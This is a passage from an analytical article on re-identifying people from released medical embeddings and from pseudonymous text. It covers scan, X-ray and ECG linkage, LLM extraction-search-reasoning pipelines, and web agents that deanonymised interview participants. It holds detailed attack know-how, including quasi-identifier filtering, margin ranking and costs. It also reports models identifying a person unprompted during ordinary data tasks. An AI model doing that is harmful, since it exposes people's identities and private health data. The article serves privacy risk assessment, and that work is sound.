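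Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, provides similar evidence. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, applied three encoders to four collections of recordings and measured how much of the variation in the embeddings came from differences between people. In all twelve combinations, the share was 13 to 89 times what random numbers would give. When they trained the encoders further to detect conditions such as dementia or stress, the share rose every time, by 10 to 63 percentage points.

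The encoders kept this information even though the tasks did not need it. For states that change within one person, such as resting or doing mental arithmetic, removing the directions that encoded identity made predictions 6 to 12 points more accurate. However, some of what Lin and colleagues count as identity may come from the recording session. One of the four collections has only one recording per person, so anything peculiar to that recording, including how the electrodes sat on the head, looks like a trait of the person.

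The argument also depends on identity being separable from medically useful information. In EEG, the two are partly separable. Much of the personal signature in two of the three encoders came from a broad background signal that researchers usually remove as a nuisance, and filtering it out lowered the accuracy of a simple identity classifier by 9 to 19 points. The overlap is harder to avoid in brain anatomy, where the amount of grey matter in each part of the brain is useful for studying dementia and also helps distinguish Ruth from other patients.

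Training on identity makes matching much more accurate. On the same 1,000 patients, CLIP, another encoder trained on captioned pictures, had a rank-1 accuracy of 31.6%. Tian and colleagues raised this to 73.0% by training CLIP to recognise patients, and their own specialised model reached 91.5%. In a separate collection of 1,814 patients who had both a chest X-ray and a CT scan, the specialised model matched X-rays to the right patient's CT scan 87.3% of the time without training on such pairs.

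These higher figures show how much identifying information the images contain, and the released embeddings may leak less. The clinic cannot retrain the encoder that produced the hospital's released embeddings, but it can train a small model to predict whether two embeddings come from the same person.

### Chest X-rays and eyes

Machines could match chest X-rays from the same person before general-purpose encoders became common in medicine. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to do this on 800,000 pairs of images from a public collection. It recognised 97% of same-person pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. At the same setting, it wrongly matched 4.6% of pairs from different people.

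Embeddings can re-identify patients even without such training. In *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models*, Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for later reuse. They re-identified 40.3% of colour photographs of the retina, 25.9% of chest X-rays and 46.3% of optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to show the layers of the retina in cross-section. When they trained a model on the re-identification task itself, the rates rose to 82.3% for photographs, 63.7% for X-rays and 93.9% for OCT.

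The number of people and the number of images per person also matter here. Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, calculate that the test on retinal photographs involved about 180 patients, with an average of about 22 images each. A typical photograph therefore had about twenty other images of the same patient that would count as correct matches.

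Some of those others may have been almost the same picture. According to Bajar and colleagues, a later reply by Justin Engelmann and others questioned whether some of these results reflect anything specific to foundation models, since similar images or similar imaging conditions might explain them instead. Its title attributes the matches to "near-identical images".

A photographer may take two pictures of an eye within a minute, with the same camera, lighting and focus. If both are in the test, almost any comparison method will match them, even one not designed for eye images. A rank-1 accuracy of 40.3% might then mostly reflect how often patients had a near-duplicate in the collection. It would be little evidence that Ruth's two scans, taken three years apart, could be matched. The result would still be relevant if the clinic had somehow obtained another image from her hospital visit, but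 then it would hardly need a sophisticated encoder to match the two.

### Studies that rule out near-identical images

A study can rule out matches between near-duplicates by leaving out images from the same visit, or by requiring months or years between them. The brain study removed same-session repeats from MIRIAD, and scans in OASIS-2 are at least a year apart, so AnatCL's 92.1% on OASIS-2 cannot come from near-duplicates. Comparing an encoder with a simpler method on the same images shows whether the encoder contributes anything. On OASIS-2, only AnatCL and DINO-ViT did better than the fifteen measurements.

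Vargas Quiros and colleagues, who wanted to find photographs filed under the wrong patient, ran the most careful test on eyes. They trained an encoder on 227,004 photographs from a Dutch study that has followed people for up to 32 years. They removed near-duplicates from the test by keeping only one photograph of each part of the retina per visit and camera, and they compared each photograph only with older ones. The encoder ranked the correct eye first for 99.7% of photographs in the Dutch study, among about 4,400 eyes on average. The figure was the same when they put the near-duplicates back.

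The model also worked on two collections it had not trained on, with rates of 97.6% in an American study and 97.2% in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The British result best addresses the objection about near-duplicates, because each eye had only one photograph per visit, so the correct match always came from a different visit. Image quality made more difference than near-duplicates did. The rate was 99.9% among the better half of the British photographs and 93.5% among the worse half. These rates apply only to usable photographs, because the researchers had first removed those that showed no recognisable anatomy, about 6% of the British set.

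This encoder learned from patients' identities, so its success shows that retinal photographs can identify people, but not that general-purpose embeddings of them can do so equally well. In *Revealing Eye-dentity*, Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the hospital's. They left general and specialist encoders unchanged and trained only a small classifier to judge whether two sets of features from OCT scans came from the same person. With RETFound, an encoder made for retinal images, rank-1 accuracy was 78% on high-resolution scans, and general-purpose encoders did only slightly worse. Accuracy fell substantially on lower-resolution scans and was close to chance when the two scans came from different devices.

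The failure across devices suggests that these features, like those of brain scans, partly reflect the machine used. This does little harm to matching when everyone's data comes from the same machine, and it can help the attacker if each patient always uses the same machine and different patients use different machines.

An attacker may be able to remove this dependence through training. Vargas Quiros and colleagues had photographs of the same eyes from several cameras, so their encoder could learn to disregard the camera. But they did not report a test in which every reference photograph came from a different camera than the photograph being matched. Limiting the search to the same camera lowered rank-1 accuracy from 99.7% to 99.3%, but it also left fewer photographs of each eye to match. The question is also open for brain embeddings, because Bajar and colleagues give no separate results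 for people scanned on two different machines.

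## What the attacker must already hold

The clinic can put Ruth's name on row P-4471 because it already has a named scan of her and a copy of the encoder. Most people who download the hospital's file have no scan of anybody in it, and they can't get names from the embeddings alone.

The auxiliary data an attacker brings to a release are of four kinds. A reference record, such as the clinic's scan of Ruth, can be compared with the released rows. Narrowing facts, such as her sex, her age band or the year of her scan, reduce the number of candidates. These are the quasi-identifiers of Sweeney's attack. Labelled data are examples with known answers, which the attacker can use to train an attack model. They might be pairs of scans from one person, embeddings of people whose sex is on record, or embeddings together with the scans they came from. The people in these examples don't have to be in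 the hospital's file. Access to the encoder lets the attacker turn new records into embeddings comparable with the released ones.

| Attack on released embeddings | Reference record of the target | Narrowing facts | Labelled data | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linkage | Needed | Help | Help | Needed |
| Re-identification | Needed, with a name | Help | Help | Needed |
| Attribute inference | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
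| Membership inference | Needed | Not needed | Help | The trained model itself |
| Inversion | Not needed | Not needed | Usually needed | Needed |

Access to the hospital's encoder matters only if the hospital releases embeddings without the scans. If it releases the scans, the attacker can run them and the scans they already hold through any encoder, including one that appears years later.

Facts that narrow the pool of candidates can replace the reference scan if a public list links them to names, as the Cambridge voter list did for Weld. They are rarely enough when a file contains few of them. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* reports that demographic and clinical facts made two of 3,662 participants across eight brain-imaging datasets potentially identifiable. But facts too weak to identify anyone on their own can still help a great deal if a model ranks the remaining candidates.

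### Matching X-rays to written reports

The reference record can be a written report instead of another image. Radiologists write a report for each X-ray, and a hospital might release the images while restricting the reports. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested an attacker who has the images and, separately, a collection of reports from the same population, and who tries to match the reports to the images. This attacker could be a researcher with permission to use the reports. The study did not measure how often anyone has both.

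The attacker uses a vision-language model, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Developers train the two together on X-rays paired with their reports, so that each X-ray ends up closer to its own report than to other people's. Both encoders produce vectors in a shared space, so the attacker can compute the cosine similarity between an image and a report just as between two scans. An X-ray showing fluid around the left lung should land near reports that mention fluid on the left. However, many reports mention this, and many reports of healthy lungs are worded much like one another.

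Google's MedSigLIP-448, the best of eight public models, ranked the right report first for only 0.40% of the X-rays in ReXGradient-160K, a public collection from 70 institutions. That is about a hundred times better than guessing among the 24,587 reports, but an attacker who accepted every top match would still almost always be wrong.

The attacker can narrow the search by discarding every report that doesn't fit the attributes published with the X-ray. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used sex, five-year age band and projection (whether the beam passed through the chest from the back or the front). For a typical X-ray this leaves 327 reports, so the three facts supply about 6.2 of the 14.6 bits needed to pick one out of 24,587. The attacker must know the same facts about the reports, but the reports' text seldom includes them. Keyword searches found sex in 4% of ReXGradient's reports, age in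 5% and projection in 13%. In practice, the attacker needs a table of these facts as well as the reports.

The attacker can also decline to guess, as in the Netflix attack. After filtering, each X-ray *i* has a best-scoring report and a runner-up, and the difference between their scores is the margin:

$$m_i=s_{(1)}(i)-s_{(2)}(i)$$

Suppose the two best reports for one X-ray score 0.41 and 0.33, while those for another score 0.45 and 0.44. The attacker trusts the first X-ray's match more, despite its lower score, because it leads the second-best report by 0.08 rather than 0.01. Choosing by this margin beat choosing by the best score in eight of nine comparisons.

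Selective linkage precision is the share of correct matches among the *k* X-rays with the largest margins:

$$P(k)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S_k}c_i$$

Here *S*ₖ is the set of those X-rays, and *cᵢ* is 1 if the correct report has the highest score for X-ray *i* and 0 otherwise. When *S*ₖ contains every X-ray, *P*(*k*) is rank-1 accuracy. The attacker can compute the margins without knowing any correct pairs, but measuring the precision requires those pairs, which the hospital has.

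These are the results for the 100 most confident matches in ReXGradient:

| What the attacker uses | Reports searched | Candidates for a typical X-ray | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24,587 | 24,587 | 1.98% |
| Sex, age band and projection | 24,587 | 327 | 24.99% |
| Model, sex, age band and projection | 24,587 | 327 | 67.68% |
| Sex, age band, projection and year | 24,587 | 24 | 55.90% |
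| Model, sex, age band, projection and year | 24,587 | 24 | 99.05% |
| Model, sex, age band and projection | 123,100 | 1,711 | 37.23% |

The percentages are averages over 1,000 random resamplings of the patients, so they are not whole numbers. An attacker without the model picks the X-rays with the fewest candidates and guesses among those candidates.

The model and the three facts together achieve far more than the sum of their separate results. In a search of the whole collection, some stranger's report nearly always fits the X-ray slightly better than the right one. Filtering by the three facts removes almost 99% of the strangers' reports, and the model can then choose among the few hundred that match. On the 100 X-rays the combined attack chose, a random guess among the filtered reports would have been right 3.57% of the time, so a small number of candidates does not alone explain its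 success.

When the attacker knows the year of the examination, the attack almost always succeeds on these 100 X-rays. Much of that success doesn't depend on the model, since the four facts alone give a success rate of 55.90%. ReXGradient is the only one of the study's three collections that publishes the true year. The hospital's file in Ruth's case also includes it.

Even a precision of 99.05% is a poor measure of the risk to the average patient, because the attacker chose the 100 easiest X-rays out of more than 25,000. With the three facts and no year, about 68 of the attacker's 100 links are correct, and the attacker can't tell which. Precision falls to 28.74% for the 1,000 most confident matches and to 5.94% for all of them. A hospital needs both measures, because it would overlook those 68 patients if it used only rank-1 accuracy and overstate the danger to everyone else if it used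 only the precision at 100.

The last row of the table is the better guide for a hospital that releases everything, because the first five rows use only the part of the collection that the researchers set aside for testing, about a fifth of it. Against all 123,100 reports, the same X-rays had about five times as many candidates, and precision fell to 37.23%. The other two collections were harder to attack from the start. With the three facts, the model matched 35.38% of the top 100 in MIMIC-CXR and 9.48% in CheXpert Plus, where every X-ray has the same projection, so knowing it doesn't narrow the candidates.

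Mistakes in the attacker's facts also reduce precision, which dropped from 67.68% to 41.26% when each attribute was wrong 5% of the time. The correct report then passes all three filters in 0.95³, or 86%, of cases, which by itself would only reduce precision to about 58%. Part of the remaining loss may come from mistakes that put an X-ray into a rare category with few candidate reports. Margins tend to be larger when there are fewer candidates, so the attacker becomes confident about X-rays whose correct reports have been filtered out.

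Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues strengthened a weak model, BioViL-T, by training new layers on top of its two encoders with public pairs of chest X-rays and reports. With the three facts as a filter, this smaller model's precision for the top 100 rose from 24.10% to 68.80% in ReXGradient and from 2.01% to 34.35% in CheXpert Plus. None of the extra training they tried, even with differential privacy, brought linkage below the level of the published model. A hospital that tests its release only against models as published may underestimate an attacker who has time to train one further.

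### When the right record may be missing

All these figures apply only if the right report is in the attacker's collection, and a large margin is no evidence that it is. The researchers tested this by removing the right report for some X-rays and comparing their margins with those of X-rays whose reports remained. Across three models and three collections, the X-ray whose report was present had the larger margin in 49.9% to 50.2% of comparisons, no better than chance.

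This is because the margin compares the two best candidates without measuring whether either is a good match. With the three facts as a filter, the right report was among the top five for only 17% of X-rays. For the other 83%, both reports that set the margin belong to other patients, so removing the right report doesn't change it. The Netflix attack could usually detect that its target was missing because a subscriber's true record scored far above all the others, which an X-ray's true report seldom does.

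The most confident matches are only slightly more trustworthy when some X-rays have no correct report in the collection. When a quarter of the X-rays had none, those X-rays made up 20% of the top 100 matches, and precision fell to 55.97%. When half had none, they made up 46%, and precision was 38.52%.

An attacker can try to learn when to reject a match. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, using electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They combined five public collections, with 106 people according to their table and 109 according to their abstract, and cut the recordings into eight-second segments. The attacker has named recordings of some of these people and trains a neural network to identify which of these known people a new segment comes from. The test also includes unknown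 people, about whom the attacker has no data. If the network's confidence in its best answer is below a threshold, the attacker labels the segment unknown.

At the threshold the researchers preferred, the attacker mistook 15.6% of unknown people for known ones and 12.8% of known people for unknown ones. Such errors matter more when the attacker doesn't know most of the people in a release. If the attacker knew 100 people in a release of 1,000, these rates would produce about 87 matches for known people and 140 for unknown people.

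The abstract reports 85% accuracy for an attacker with partial knowledge, but the paper's own comparison of attackers gives 74% for partial knowledge and 86% for an attacker who trained on recordings of everyone in the target data. Both error rates also fall steadily as the threshold rises, from 40.5% and 35.8% at the lowest setting. That can't happen if only the threshold changes, because a stricter threshold should reject more known people along with the unknown ones.

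The attacker's recordings also came from the same collections as the targets', so a known person's training and test segments may come from one session with one device. Near-identical images cause the same problem. The study shows that an attacker can learn to reject some strangers, but 74% probably overstates how well an attacker could match a smartwatch recording to a hospital's.

### Public photographs and genomes

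Named scans and heart recordings are hard for outsiders to get, but named photographs of faces are common online. Earlier studies had matched genomes to detailed three-dimensional face scans, which raised the fear that anyone could use social media to put names to anonymous genomes. Venkatesaramani, Malin and Vorobeychik (2021), in *Re-identification of Individuals in Genomic Datasets Using Public Face Images*, tested whether ordinary photographs would work. They found public pictures of 126 people who had posted their genomes on the website OpenSNP, often by searching other sites for the same username.

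Their method estimates four traits from the photograph, namely sex, hair colour, eye colour and skin colour, using networks trained on labelled pictures of celebrities. It then scores each genome by how probable it makes those traits:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{t}\log P(z_t\mid\text{genome})$$

The sum is over the four traits, and *zₜ* is the value the network predicts from the photograph. A genome with a 90% chance of brown eyes scores higher for a brown-eyed face than one with a 20% chance.

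The best-scoring genome was the right one at most 25% of the time, and only when there were about ten genomes to choose from. With more than a hundred, success was negligible. Even the 25% figure is for an attacker who reads every trait correctly and has a file that includes the person's genome. When the attacker could name five genomes for each face, the right one was among them nearly 80% of the time in the smallest groups and just under 20% of the time in groups of more than a hundred.

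The small number of faces the method can distinguish explains most of this. It recognises two sexes and three values for each of the other three traits, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations. These provide at most 5.8 bits of information, but picking one person out of 126 takes about 7. More accurate networks can't exceed that limit, though a method that also used the shape of the face might. Venkatesaramani and colleagues warn that better photographs or better AI would raise the risk, but they expect it to remain limited.

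They also point out that the attack poses a considerable risk when the attacker can narrow the candidates beforehand. Somebody who knows that a genome belongs to one of ten colleagues has this advantage. The reassuring result is also an average over people, which can hide those most at risk. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* reports that membership inference attacks on medical models succeeded almost perfectly against some patients even when their overall success was close to guessing. It is still unknown whether linkage attacks follow the same pattern.

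### Intent and "substantial" data

In a commentary quoted by AuntMinnie, Rui Santos and colleagues say that linkage takes "deliberate intent and substantial auxiliary data" in most clinical or research settings. They accept that some risk remains and that a breach of widely used models could affect many people. But they think the main danger comes from combining a model's output with outside data, and they fear that overstating the danger would slow useful research. *Global healthcare fairness* argues that open datasets from diverse patients help make prediction models accurate for more people, so hospitals give up some of that benefit when they withhold data.

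The commentary is right that this kind of linking takes intent, since nobody compares 20 million pairs of embeddings by accident. But this offers little protection, because privacy rules exist largely because some people will do it on purpose. The purpose can also be harmless. Vargas Quiros and colleagues were looking for misfiled photographs, and a research group that merges two datasets may search for duplicates in the same way. Either task would link records as part of routine data cleaning.

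How much data an attacker needs depends on whether they are after one person or everyone. To learn Ruth's diagnosis, the clinic needs one scan of her and a free download. To name most of the 10,000 rows, it would need named scans of most of the hospital's patients. The X-ray attack needs a large collection of reports and a table of facts about them, and the ECG attack needs named recordings of every person it will identify. Venkatesaramani's attacker needs only a photograph, which is easy to find but carries too little information. The difficulty of an attack therefore depends less on the quantity of data than on how distinctive the data are and who already has them.

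Santos and colleagues are probably right about a stranger who downloads the hospital's file out of curiosity. Their argument is much weaker for another clinic, a hospital network or a telehealth company that treats some of the same patients, because these organisations routinely hold named records. A safer reading of the claim is that it describes who can carry out the attack.

According to The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* (2026), the commentary cites re-identification rates of up to 94% for foundation models on retinal images. That figure matches Nebbia and colleagues' result for OCT scans, which they got only after training on the re-identification task itself. If that result is the source, the 94% applies to an attacker who has labelled examples and the means to train on them, and an attacker who only downloads an encoder should expect a much lower rate.

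### Auxiliary data accumulate

A hospital can check what other data exist when it releases a file, but it can't recall the file when more data appear. Suppose it published embeddings of its brain scans in 2022, when a patient named Ruth had had only one scan. No search could have found a matching record then. After her second scan in 2024, her row in the file could be linked to the new scan, even though the file hadn't changed.

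Records also leak from the places that hold them. Packhäuser and colleagues list a stolen CD, an accidental release by a radiology practice and a breach at a hospital or insurer as ways an attacker might get an image of a known patient. Even with an unnamed image, an attacker can look for the same patient in several datasets and collect the facts in each. Access controls reduce such leaks but don't rule them out. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used UK Biobank's data on half a million volunteers, and Rocher and Morley, in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, argue that leaks of this data are undermining people's trust.

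Wang and colleagues expect attackers to accumulate ECGs from wearable devices, telehealth services and leaked records, and to get better at matching as their collections grow. The paper's evidence for this improvement is slight. Accuracy was 72% when the attacker trained on 50% of the data, 71% when it trained on 60%, and 74% when it trained on 70%.

More reference records can make matching harder, since a bigger collection is more likely to contain the right record but also contains more wrong ones. In the X-ray study, precision was about the same with a small collection missing half of the right reports (38.52%) as with a large collection missing none of them (37.23%). Additional facts that narrow the search don't have this drawback if they are correct, because each one removes candidates. An attacker with a large collection therefore has good reason to look for more facts about the people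 in it, and language models that can search the web make those facts much easier to find.

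## Linking anonymous text to public profiles

Hardly anyone outside medicine has a scan of Ruth, but her writing is easier to get. Suppose she also posts on a patients' forum under a pseudonym and, over three years, mentions that she teaches chemistry, keeps bees and sings in a choir. Her page on LinkedIn, a site for professional profiles, gives her name, her school and the choir. Anyone can read both pages, but linking them used to take painstaking investigation because they have no data fields in common.

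Text embeddings remove part of that obstacle. A text encoder gives similar embeddings to passages with similar meanings, even when they share few words, so the embedding of "I teach chemistry to teenagers" should be close to that of "science teacher at a secondary school". Somebody who has collected a hundred thousand public profiles can embed each one once and then quickly compare any new text with all of them. Language models remove much of the rest, since they can summarise years of posts in a short description before the comparison and read the best candidates afterwards. With both tools, the public web can be used as a reference collection.

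### Extracting, searching and reasoning

Lermen and colleagues, whose film-forum experiment is described above, built a three-stage attack. In the extraction stage, a language model reads an account's posts and lists facts that might distinguish its owner and are likely to stay true, such as a town, a profession or an unusual hobby. The Netflix attack did not need this stage because Netflix had published its data as a table.

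The search stage embeds each list and finds the candidates with the highest cosine similarity to it. This gives a shortlist of 15 to 100 people, depending on the experiment.

In the reasoning stage, a language model reads the shortlisted descriptions and picks the most likely match. It can give a shared rare hobby more weight than a shared profession, or rule out a candidate who lives in the wrong country, whereas a similarity score combines everything in a description into a single number.

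The attacker also has to decide which matches to trust. Lermen and colleagues either asked the model how confident it was or had a smaller model judge which of two proposed matches was more plausible. They used these pairwise judgements to rank the matches.

### Precision and recall

Rank-1 accuracy is a poor measure of an attacker who may decline to answer. Precision is the share of proposed matches that are correct. Recall is the share of findable people the attacker matches correctly.

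Suppose the owners of 100 pseudonymous accounts all appear in the reference collection. The attacker proposes matches for 60 of the accounts and gets 54 right. Precision is 54/60, or 90%, and recall is 54/100, or 54%. If the attacker is stricter, proposing only 20 matches and getting 19 right, precision rises to 95% but recall falls to 19%. Because an attacker can trade one for the other, researchers usually fix the precision and report the recall.

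### Three tests with known answers

Such attacks are hard to test because nobody can check a match for an account whose owner has stayed anonymous. Lermen and colleagues therefore used accounts whose owners had revealed their identities, and single accounts that they split in two.

One test used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News data, and the attack had to find each person's account among about 89,000. The other two tests used Reddit. The film-forum experiment split each account by forum. The second Reddit test split 5,000 people's comments by date, leaving out a year in the middle so that the two halves would not discuss the same events, and mixed the later halves with those of 5,000 other people.

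| Method | Hacker News, 90% precision | Hacker News, 99% precision | Reddit by date, 90% precision | Reddit by date, 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extraction and embedding search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With reasoning over the shortlist | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With matches also ranked in pairs | not tested | not tested | 67.3% | 38.4% |

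The percentages are recall. With only 1,000 candidates in the Hacker News test, recall at 90% precision was 68.3%, matching the 68% in the paper's abstract. The full attack reached only 8.5% in the film test, probably because the descriptions contained only opinions about films and about half the users had just one film in common between their two halves.

A few extra errors would greatly change the recall figures at 99% precision. On Hacker News, 45.1% recall means about 445 correct matches, which leaves room for only four or five wrong ones. In its test of different pool sizes, the paper reports 33.0% recall at the same precision with the full pool.

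The older method's near-zero scores also need careful interpretation. It was designed for ratings and dates, but here it had to work with either a list of 332 professional attributes or only the forums a person had used. The scores show that a method designed for tables performs badly on free text, but not that every method without a language model would fail. Lermen and colleagues did not test one based on writing style.

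### What the embedding does and what the reasoning does

In the Reddit test by date, embedding similarity ranked the right profile first about 60% of the time and in the top fifteen about 80% of the time. This step eliminates most of the candidates, cutting 10,000 people to fifteen. The model can then find the right profile at most about 80% of the time, because it receives only those fifteen.

Embeddings did much worse at showing which matches to trust. When the researchers added 5,000 people with no match and sorted everyone by their best similarity score, those with a match ranked only slightly above those without. The margins in the X-ray study failed in the same way. Ranking the matches by comparing them in pairs fixed much of this problem and increased recall at 90% precision more than choosing from the shortlist did.

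Reasoning also helps more as the candidate pool grows. When the Hacker News pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates, recall at 90% precision fell from 47.6% to 26.6% with embedding search alone, but only from 68.3% to 55.2% with reasoning added.

Reasoning helps much less when the search finds little useful information. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, tried to restore the masked names, dates and places in 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Their program retrieved documents from a library, and a small language model used them to fill the gaps. With a library of general material such as case summaries and legal reports, the model restored 14.5% of the masked items exactly, and a version trained to reason restored 15.3%. When the library contained the original judgments, the figures were 48.7% and 57.2%.

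Embeddings alone can identify people who write repeatedly about the same things. Some services pass prompts to a chatbot company without saying who wrote them, but the company can still compare the prompts with its named customers' past conversations. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*. Using embeddings, they linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of about 30 users of coding assistants, and for up to 10% of the users of a general chatbot. At that setting, they also wrongly matched up to 10% of the people with no past conversations on file. If a service had equal numbers of known and unknown chatbot users, the company could misidentify as many people as it correctly identified.

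Pham and colleagues' early attempts to reorder the matches with a language model did not improve the results. On the general chatbot, counting four-character sequences sometimes worked as well as embeddings, which is another reason to doubt that only language models can link free text.

### Agents that search the web

An attacker without a ready-made collection can use a language model to search for candidates online. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals described how they use AI, with some details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) picked out 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and had a model search for the publications. The model labelled seven matches "very high" confidence, and Li accepted six after checking the papers by hand. Each attempt took about four minutes and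 cost less than 50 cents.

Some of the six publications were theses, which have a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows down who the participant could be. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Other researchers repeated the exercise. Ko and colleagues also confirmed six scientists. Lermen and colleagues identified nine of the 33 they tried, and two more of their answers seemed wrong. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) ran a search on all 1,250 interviews and kept 43 matches (3.4%) in which the same person came up in at least three of four runs. Agreement between runs is weak evidence because a model can make the same mistake four times. The matches also can't be checked against the published interviews, which contain no names.

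Wen and Li had a language model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people, so that they would know the correct identity behind each one. They chose people who had introduced themselves in question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, extracted facts from the web pages those people had linked to, and had the model work the facts into a conversation about AI at work. They then removed direct identifiers and blocked the Reddit forum from the search results. Human judges could not tell the artificial interviews from Anthropic's real ones.

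Wen and Li tested fifteen combinations of model, reasoning setting and search access. The best five included the right name in their answers for 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. Models could list several names, so many of the names were wrong, but the models' confidence labels distinguished right names from wrong ones well. For the six strongest combinations with search, counting only answers labelled "high" or "very high" raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

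Retrieval limited the attack more than reasoning did. The models answered correctly 91.2% of the time once a page naming the right person appeared in the search results, but even the best configuration found such a page for only 53.3% of interviews. Average recall among confident answers was 51% for professors, whose work is publicly indexed, compared with 6% for actors.

Masking named entities did not stop the attack, because a job, a project and a span of years can identify someone without any names. In a sample of 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved, 85.3% were still solved by at least one configuration after masking.

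Wen and Li scored answers leniently, comparing names by spelling with a threshold so low that "David Jones" would count as a correct answer for "David Smith". Such false matches probably add little to the totals, since GPT-4.1 Mini without search scored only 2.8% under the same rule.

### Identification during harmless tasks

Li and Wen asked their models to name people, or at least to find those people's work. Ko and colleagues studied inference-driven linkage, their term for a model identifying someone by combining weak clues, and tested whether it also happens when nobody asks for it. Each test uses two tables of ten records, one anonymous and one with identities, and exactly one person appears in both. The model is given an ordinary question about the tables, such as a shop asking whether customers who write reviews spend more. It is then openly asked to find anyone who appears in both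 tables.

| Model | Identified the person during a harmless task | Identified the person when asked to find an overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 85% |

Whether these tasks are harmless is debatable, because Ko and colleagues kept only tasks that needed both tables, and relating reviews to spending seems to require joining them. But when they instructed the models to protect privacy, identification during the harmless tasks fell to between 0% and 7%, while task-completion scores fell by only 5 to 10 points. So the models could mostly do the work without identifying anyone.

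People are far easier to identify in tables of ten records than in real data. In a test on real chatbot conversations, Ko and colleagues selected 30 that touched on private matters and confirmed one identification, of a member of their own group. Still, a hospital analyst who asks an AI agent to compare two files could receive a name without wanting one.

### Naming an author from memory

In Wen and Li's tests, three models that anyone can download named the right person for 15% to 28% of interviews without any search, evidently because they had learned enough about these people in training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, relied only on what the models had learned in training. They gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without search, a list of candidate authors or embeddings to compare.

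Their largest test used 15,136 confidential reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and had its records of who wrote each review. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving the model the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55.4% to 76.1%.

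The attack's success depends heavily on how much a person has published. On Reddit, the same model identified the account behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people with none. Ruth, who has a few posts on a patients' forum, would probably be safe from this attack, but a search of her LinkedIn page might still identify her.

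Desai and colleagues found that more reasoning helps a model recall what it has memorised. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 had memorised only slightly, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. This weakens an argument by Lermen and colleagues, who suggest that memory alone can't explain their success because more reasoning improved it.

### Easy targets, scarce answers and false matches

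People who link their Hacker News account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and they may write more freely than people who are. Lermen and colleagues accept that their measured recall may therefore be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should hold for other accounts. Even if it does, precision could still be lower for more careful people. In the earlier example, the attacker made 54 correct matches and 6 wrong ones. If the attacker correctly matched only 18 of 100 more careful people at the same threshold, and still made 6 errors, precision would fall from 90% to 75%.

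Splitting one person's account in two avoids selecting people who revealed their own identities, but someone who deliberately keeps two accounts separate may write differently in each. The conference reviews are better evidence on this point, because the reviewers expected to stay anonymous and the organisers' records showed who they were. However, the reviewers were researchers, who publish far more than most people.

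The choice of candidates also affects how easy it is to identify someone. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) had models pick a paper's author from five people, given only the title and abstract. When all five worked on closely related topics, two models were right about 40% and 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The task was easier when the other four came from unrelated fields. Similarly, a pool of random Reddit users may be easier to search than a pool of Ruth's fellow chemistry teachers.

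The cost of identifying people protects large groups more than individuals. Lermen and colleagues also tested an agent that searches the web, which correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users at 90% precision and cost between $1 and $4 per person. A stalker with one target could easily afford that, but running the agent on ten million accounts at $2 each would cost $20 million. Embedding search reduces the cost because it inexpensively rules out most candidates, leaving the language model only a shortlist to read.

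False matches are harder to avoid among millions of accounts. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 has a match, their attack would identify about 9% of those that do, at 90% precision. Among ten million accounts, that means about 90 correct matches and 10 wrong ones, or one wrong match per million accounts. Their test included only about 5,000 accounts without a match, too few to measure such a low rate. Even with no errors in those 5,000, the true rate could be 6 in 10,000, which would produce about 6,000 wrong matches alongside the 90 correct ones.

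An attacker can check a proposed match by hand when targeting one person, but not when processing millions, and the errors affect real people. When Wen and Li's models retrieved the right person's name but gave a different final answer, that answer was another specific individual 81.6% of the time.

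## Rebuilding the record from its vector

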